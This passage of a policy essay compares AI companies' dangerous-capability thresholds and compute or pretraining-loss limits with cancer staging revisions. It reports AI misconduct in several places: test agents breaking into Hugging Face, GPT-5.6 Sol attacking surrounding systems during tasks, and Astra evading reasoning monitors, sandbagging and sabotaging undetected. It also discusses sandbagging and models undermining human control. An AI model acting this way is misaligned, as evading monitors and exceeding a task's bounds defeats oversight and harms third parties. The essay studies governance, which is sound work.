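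5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could undo it.

OpenAI put some risks that fail these tests into "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. These risks include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and survive, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on evaluations.

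OpenAI put persuasion in neither list, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed a response from society as a whole. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of covert influence operations. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The fifth seems most likely, because a campaign that slowly changes opinions is neither sudden nor obviously beyond repair.

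Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing and pointed to OpenAI's old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could clearly cause severe harm. OpenAI's reasoning works for ordinary political advertising but not for that extreme case, and OpenAI could at least have made persuasion a Research Category.

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's published frameworks in May 2026, when the company released a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so readers now need both documents to see which risks the company manages.

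### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

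The clause changes the safeguards but not the classification. A High model would still be High, much as two hospitals can treat stage III patients differently without changing anyone's stage, so the record of classifications stays consistent. But the promise to stay more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has almost no protection.

OpenAI can also reach the same result less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it always considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and here the framework does not require a public statement. Google DeepMind's framework similarly counts weak safeguards on other public models as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk, and does not require the company to announce that it has used this reasoning. OpenAI's posts about Astra, the first model it rated Critical, do not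 invoke the clause.

### How Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. The company gave no scores.

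The announcement came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later, and that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved. Astra was not involved.

The breach and the Astra finding led to overlapping changes in development. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models. After the Astra finding it did the following:

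- It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and better encryption of the model's files.
- It extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It had already required this for training and testing of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs continued.

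OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, all in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text, and it found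 and used two "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers did not know about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser when someone opened a web page file, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of a large advance, but it does not by itself show that the model meets every part of the definition. The threshold refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a large improvement, with success on its hard challenges rising from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". If OpenAI classified the model higher than the evidence required, it erred in the safer direction, as Anthropic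 did with its weapons safeguards.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had strengthened, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the systems that read its written reasoning, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected.

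### What the UK institute found

The UK government's AI Security Institute published a test of the finished models on 1 December. The test used a simulated company network, Zero Energy, which had passed a security design review and whose builders had not planted any route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April the best model had taken over only a small, weakly defended network.

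GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits of the result. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

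The result fits OpenAI's Critical rating. It is mainly evidence for the second half of the definition, complete attacks on hardened targets, where OpenAI's published evidence was weakest. An outside body tested the ability behind the rating on a task that OpenAI did not design, which is as close as these cases come to the external validation of a cancer stage. The result confirms the model's ability, but cannot show how much harm that ability would cause with safeguards on and defenders present.

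### A rating without a written standard

The 2025 framework set no standard for the safeguards a Critical model needs. It said that OpenAI should "halt further development" until it had specified one, and that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Astra reached the Critical level, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December 2026. On 18 August the company wrote only that it would "evolve" the framework.

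OpenAI worked out the Critical safeguards while applying them, and described them in blog posts and the system card. It stopped some of Astra's development and let the rest continue under the new controls. That may have been a reasonable response, and the company disclosed a good deal. But outsiders could not compare the safeguards with a standard written before a model was waiting for release. The AJCC's delay of the breast cancer tables shows the value of finding such gaps before the rules are in use.

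### Google DeepMind's Critical levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it works out how a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* set levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

| Version | Date | Main change to the levels |
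|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | First Critical levels |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Recommended security for each Critical level |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Critical level for harmful manipulation added; large internal uses covered for AI research |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Tracked levels added; security raised for the misuse levels |

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision added a manipulation level five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say a model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google called the level exploratory because research on the subject is young. Including an exploratory level seems better than leaving the risk out, as long as the label does not become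 an excuse for never testing for it.

The same revision addressed models that might resist their operators. Google already required a safety case, a structured argument that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, before it released a model at a Critical level. It extended this requirement to large-scale use inside the company for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### What the Tracked levels add

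The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for risks of harm that is "significant" but not "severe". It applies them in only two of its four areas.

| Area | Tracked level | Critical level | Security level for Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to risk significant harm | Helps the same actors enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
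| Cyberattacks | None | Adds severe harm through high-impact attacks | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | None | As described above, exploratory | 2+ |
| AI research and misalignment | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control | Substantial acceleration of AI progress; full automation of a research team | 3 and 4 |

The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND. Google's "2+" adds protection against employees and well-resourced criminal groups.

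A model that reaches a Tracked level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, which a governance body must accept before release. At a Critical level, Google must add a safety case. The Tracked level for stealth also requires periodic reassessments, which cover risky uses inside the company.

Google has a third marker, the alert threshold, set a little below each Critical level. A model that reaches it may reach the Critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates and draws up a response plan. If it decides that the model is still far from the Critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This can be a fair correction if the threshold was badly placed,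 but a company that moves a threshold after a model has reached it should publish its reasons.

The new levels are partly a relabelling. Earlier versions had exploratory Critical levels for a model that begins to reason deceptively. Version 3.1 merged that area into AI research and gave it only the Tracked level for stealth, so the same concern now has a milder label.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the GovAI team, welcomes the Tracked levels as a way to manage risks before they become severe. It objects that the framework never explains where "significant" ends and "severe" begins, that the stealth level is vague, and that the governance section does not say who can block a release. The first objection is the most serious because the two weapons levels differ only in those two words. Laboratory trials that test whether novices succeed with a model's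 help can't show how many people would die. Google would need at least a figure, such as the one OpenAI uses to define severe harm.

### Fewer levels or more

A level is worth keeping if people do something different when a case reaches it. The lung cancer committee used that reasoning to keep stages IIIC and IVA apart, although survival was nearly the same in both. By this test OpenAI was right to drop Low and Medium as decision levels, since deciding between them took effort and changed nothing. It could still have published the underlying test scores in a consistent form, which would have preserved the warning that critics said was lost.

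Google's new levels come with duties, so they pass the test in principle. But they also add a boundary that reviewers can dispute, and that boundary gives warning only if models stop between the levels. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor solved it every time, so a single release might have crossed a level between High and Critical. Google's one Critical level for cyberattacks has the opposite problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra could both fall within it despite the difference between them.

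More levels would not necessarily rank models by danger either, because the levels measure what a model can do and give little information about how it tends to behave. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, took part in a real break-in. In OpenAI's later tests, run without cyber safeguards, it tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task in 56% of cases, while Astra, rated Critical, never did. The anal cancer stages had a similar fault, but the committee could see it in the survival data.

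### What happened to the older models

Neither company appears to have reclassified its earlier models. When OpenAI announced its concern about Astra, it restated that GPT-5.6 Sol and its other earlier models had been assessed at High or below for cyber ability. The later UK test gave no reason to raise Sol's level.

Merging levels is the easier change to apply to old records. Anyone can relabel an old Low or Medium rating as "below High" if the High boundary has not moved. But OpenAI's revision also split autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication, so converting an old autonomy rating requires going back to the test results. Old persuasion ratings have no equivalent in the new framework.

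Adding a level requires more information. When M1c was split in two, lung cancer registries needed to know how many organ systems had metastases. Google's framework requires a full assessment before a new model's first release and again when a later version is substantially more capable, but it does not require one for existing models when the company adds a level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out five months before the Tracked levels, so it could not rate the model against them. If a later Gemini model reaches the Tracked level for weapons, readers will not know whether it is the first to do so or only the first that Google checked. Google could settle this by applying the new levels to the test results it already holds for Gemini 3 Pro.

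## Training compute and pretraining loss: limits on a single number

OpenAI needed several days of testing and expert judgement before it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany wanted a cutoff that a company could check before training starts, so they chose training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss. Companies can calculate both numbers to several digits, but either one can rank a weaker model above a stronger one.

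### Three legal cutoffs

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| What counts | All training, plus other work that raises ability before release, such as fine-tuning and making synthetic data | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Modelled on California's rule |
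| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Who can change the figure | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | The legislature |

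Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and the company can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the cutoff into the same class, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. California's SB 53 defines the models it covers by its own compute cutoff, so no official can add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. The law reserves its heaviest duties, including the safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

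The bill New York's legislature first passed also covered cheaper models trained on a frontier model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act applies from January 2027.

Article 51 of the EU law requires the Commission to amend the figure when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new figure from January 2027 onwards, but the legislature has to pass another law to adopt it.

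### Frontier models below the cutoff

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many used far less and that outsiders usually overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

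Such models fall below the cutoffs in California and New York. California's SB 53 would not require a report on them, although Anthropic may still have other duties under the law because of its larger models. The word "most" allows for those larger models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had used less.

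Many of the same models are probably still above the EU's cutoff, which is a tenth of California's. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would be at less than half of California's figure but four times the EU's. Only a model below the EU's cutoff would fall outside all three laws, and "far less" is too vague to show whether any Claude model did. The EU's total may also be higher than Anthropic's, because it includes the compute used to make synthetic data.

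A fixed cutoff also covers less each year, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations, the SB 53 cutoff, when California's governor signed the law in September 2025 would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by September 2027, barely above the EU's cutoff of 10²⁵.

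Training compute did have advantages for regulators. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers used to improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, which takes scarce chips and a lot of energy. Governments could therefore see who was scaling up and roughly predict what the resulting models could do. Compute is still easy to know in advance, but it predicts ability less well now that so much progress comes from better algorithms and reinforcement learning. backslashN worries about plans for international agreements that assume inspectors can monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If the necessary size keeps falling, unmonitored clusters will eventually be large enough to train one.

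### Pachocki's proposal

Pretraining loss reflects gains in efficiency that a count of training operations does not. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If it gave a probability of *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over text it has not seen. Researchers often quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. At a loss of 0.90 the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and at 0.70 about 50%.

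Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

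*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Later limits would work the same way.

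The proposal leaves out the value of the first limit and who would judge whether a company had kept to it. Several OpenAI employees soon said that the proposal was not meant to be specific. These details matter because the window is narrow. Loss falls by 0.02 in about seven weeks at the recent rate, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate.

The acceleration has more than one possible explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, the rate should slow once OpenAI has caught up, so a few more data points would help test this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz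 notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small, but doubts that the shape is an artefact.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes them.

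First, pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. Kaplan's evidence is a set of OpenAI models that Anthropic scored on its own capability index. The loss figures below come from a self-published Chinese commentary, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), and fit what the other reports describe in words.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index score |
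|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 was more capable. The concordance index, which cancer researchers use to test how well a stage ranks patients, can measure this problem. Of the six pairs that the four models form, loss ranks one correctly (GPT-4o below GPT-4.5), ranks two wrongly and ties on three. Counting each tie as half, that gives 2.5 out of 6, or 0.42, which is worse than chance. A critic picked these four models to make a point, so they are not a fair sample, but loss also tracks capability poorly over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have let nearly all of OpenAI's progress through until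 late 2025.

The second drawback is that a company could deliberately worsen its loss figure while barely reducing the model's real ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but catching subtler ones would require auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. In some cases, such as when a company switches to predicting several tokens at once, it may be unclear whether anyone has cheated.

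Kaplan's third point is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of models acting against human intentions is greater. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also takes from Kaplan's post the concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, because the unused methods could leak or produce a sudden jump in capabilities once someone lifts the limit.

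Pretraining loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one model cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text. Nasopharyngeal cancer researchers needed common reference samples for the same reason.

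Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already written "and other measurements" and had named advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his idea, so the two scientists are closer than the exchange may suggest. Kaplan's additions would close the largest gap, but they are much harder to measure than loss. A model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability in a test, and METR and Anthropic could not settle whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research even with full access to the company's data. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be worth having as proposed if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they prefer other ways of slowing development.

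### How a capability index works

Kaplan's first addition requires a single score for general ability. The best-known public one is an index from the research group Epoch AI. Models take different tests, so a plain average would be unfair to those that took the hard ones. The index instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, explains that the index can therefore score a model from any subset of the tests.

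Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If α is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so the first model is three units more capable. With hundreds of results, a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit them all.

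The units of Epoch's scores are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original scale and scores 150 on the current one. The scores are also uncertain. At the end of 2025, four models on Epoch's list had confidence intervals that contained 153.

| Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 149.8–156.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 |
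| o3-pro | 148.8 | 146.9–153.7 |

A limit of 153 would have covered only Gemini 3 Pro, although the other three models could plausibly have been above it too. These intervals are wide compared with the gaps between leading models, but narrow compared with the 26 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 (125.8) and GPT-5.2. The index is therefore much more reliable for distinguishing generations of models than for distinguishing rivals.

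Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch's index. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. For o3, Anthropic's version gives 149, while Epoch's gives 146.8, with an interval whose upper end is 148.9. A shared limit would require everyone to use the same index and the same set of tests.

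Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. OpenAI's loss curve does not show this change. Its break comes in February 2026, nearly two years later. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the faster progress may not extend to work whose answers are hard to check, because the available benchmarks lean towards programming and mathematics.

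### How a time horizon works

METR expresses a model's ability in human working time. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimate how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The fitted curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

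where t is the human time for a task, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the decline. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, chosen for simplicity, a model would succeed at 75% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% reliability would be only three hours. A 12-hour horizon is therefore no promise that the model can take over a 12-hour job.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the longest time horizons of public models are up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

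Individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's earlier tasks, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of those tasks were too hard for the model, and METR had estimated rather than measured the human times for many of the longest ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

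When setting a limit, it helps to convert the error in a horizon estimate into time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. METR could be badly wrong about whether a model's horizon is 12 hours or 27 hours and still be right to within half a year about when models reach 27 hours.

### Does a limit need equal units?

Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, with each unit representing the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Benchmark scores have floors and ceilings. The intervals on a capability index depend on the S-shaped curve its makers assumed, and other curves fit the data about as well. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which correlates with intelligence but is not proportional to it. Time horizons behave like exponentiated index scores. The step from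 Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) took two and a half months and was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was about one and a quarter doublings.

None of this matters for a simple limit. If we replace every score on an index, and its limit of 150, with their squares or logarithms, the same models are still above the limit. Cancer staging has always worked this way. Stage III need not be as much worse than stage II as stage II is than stage I, and the PSA cutpoint of 10 would classify the same men if laboratories reported the logarithm. A limit does need scores that rank models reliably, which Lewis grants that benchmarks roughly provide, and a scale that stays fixed while the rule is in force. In Kaplan's examples, loss did not rank models reliably.

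Equal units do matter for rules about speed, and such a rule has to name its unit. Anthropic's threshold for AI research refers to progress at double the baseline rate. Suppose a model's time horizon goes from 4 hours to 8 in one year and to 16 in the next. The rate of progress has doubled if measured in hours, from four a year to eight, but has stayed at one a year if measured in doublings. Anthropic partly names its unit by converting its example into growth in effective computing power, but METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up used the index.

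The objection is weaker when the change is sudden. Any smooth rescaling stretches the curve by the same factor just before and just after a sharp break, so the ratio of the two speeds at the break doesn't change. Lewis's argument therefore applies less to the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss than to a comparison between 2023 and 2026. In practice, researchers need many months of data on each side of the break to estimate a speed, and over a period that long the choice of units can affect the ratio again.

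Lewis also raises an objection that applies even to the order of models over time. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the tests change as the models do. A new generation of tests could make steady progress look faster, or hide a real acceleration. Both the index and the time horizon depend on such tests, and Lewis warns that the speed-up both show in 2024 could come from a shared flaw. Pretraining loss on a fixed text doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to keep measuring it.

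### Trigger, early warning and record

The four numbers become available at different times. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, measure loss after pretraining, and calculate an index score only after the last stage of training. A time horizon takes longer, since METR needs tasks that skilled people have already timed. Doctors similarly assign a clinical stage first and a pathological stage later, and they record both.

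| Number | Trigger | Early warning | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | For light duties, such as notifying a regulator | Earliest of the four, but misses gains in efficiency | Simple to keep; says little about ability across years |
| Pretraining loss | Only beside a measure taken after all training | Good for the next model's raw strength, before reinforcement learning | Good within one company on a fixed text |
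| Capability index | For starting a full assessment | Catches gains from reinforcement learning, after they have happened | Good if the benchmark results and the version of the index are kept |
| Time horizon | Weak for a single model near the top of the range | Good for forecasting when a level will arrive | Easy to understand; needs its interval and task set |

Compute thresholds should trigger duties that impose little burden when the alarm is false. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations suits this purpose better than California's 10²⁶, because it still covers more of the models that matter and the Commission can add others. California could lower its threshold without much harm to small companies, since its heaviest duties already depend on revenue.

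An index score is the best of the four for deciding when a model needs closer examination, because it covers all of training and ranks generations well. It should not determine which safeguards a model needs, because it averages many abilities, and two models with the same score can differ greatly in biology or hacking, the abilities that the capability thresholds cover. The limit should apply to the upper end of the score's interval, so that a company gains nothing by measuring imprecisely. On Epoch's 2025 list, a limit of 153 would then have caught four models instead of one.

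Loss is most useful as a published record that doesn't trigger any action by itself. A company that has to stop at a loss of 0.70 has a reason to make its loss look worse, but a company that only has to publish the figure has much less reason to distort it. Part of this record already exists. Anthropic's curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023 and, according to 机器之心, includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last with a much lower loss and a markedly higher index score than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Outsiders had no other way to see that jump coming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic also measured their models'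 loss per character on the same text, outsiders could compare the two curves.

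## A revision procedure for AI thresholds, and where the comparison fails

If developers published comparable loss curves and index scores, outsiders could follow how fast models improve. Someone would still have to decide when to move a threshold, and staging bodies and AI developers make that decision very differently. The table applies the four questions to all eight cases.

| Case | Who decided? | On what evidence? | Who resisted? | What happened to old records? |
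|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | IASLC proposed; UICC and AJCC adopted | Survival of 87,043 patients (ninth edition) | Mainly the committee itself, which turned down weak changes | Hospitals can restage patients if they kept tumour size |
| Bowel cancer | UICC and AJCC; Britain and the Netherlands declined | Little for the sixth edition, large registries later | National pathology bodies | Countries' figures stopped being comparable |
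| Thyroid cancer | AJCC | 9,484 patients staged both ways | Researchers who found no step at any age | Survival fell in every stage, on paper only |
| Breast and prostate cancer | AJCC | About 305,000 patients for the first breast table; 122 calculators judged | Registry agencies, whose trial run exposed problems | Many old breast cases lack receptor results |
| Nasopharyngeal cancer | Chinese and Hong Kong researchers with AJCC and UICC | 4,914 patients, checked on 2,990 others | Little open opposition, but treatment guidelines lag | 88% of one hospital's sample changed stage; one patient changed treatment |
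| Anthropic | Its executives and board | Tests, staff surveys, expert judgement | Outside reviewers and critics | Nobody can convert results from replaced thresholds |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Company leaders | Tests and expert judgement, with one UK government test afterwards | Outside commentators | No public re-rating of earlier models |
| Compute and loss limits | Legislators for compute; nobody yet for loss | Counts of operations; loss curves | Anthropic, on loss | Figures stay valid, but a fixed compute cutoff misses more models each year |

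British pathologists who rejected the sixth edition kept using the fifth, because each laboratory held its own slides and could classify them under either edition. Critics of Anthropic's May 2026 wording can object in public, but they can't keep applying the April wording because Anthropic holds nearly all the test results.

### How much risk is too much

A committee can't say whether a threshold is too high or too low unless it knows how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define this with risk thresholds and use those to help set capability thresholds. Other industries already publish such limits. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators regard a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly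 acceptable below one in a million.

Suppose a government decided that AI may add at most one chance in 1,000 a year of a successful biological attack. If ten groups attempt one each year, a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 10,000. If a hundred groups try, the limit drops to one in 100,000. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, so the capability threshold is just as uncertain.

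This is roughly why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They add that a company with a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit. It therefore seems sensible for governments to decide how much risk is acceptable and for technical specialists to work out which abilities would exceed it.

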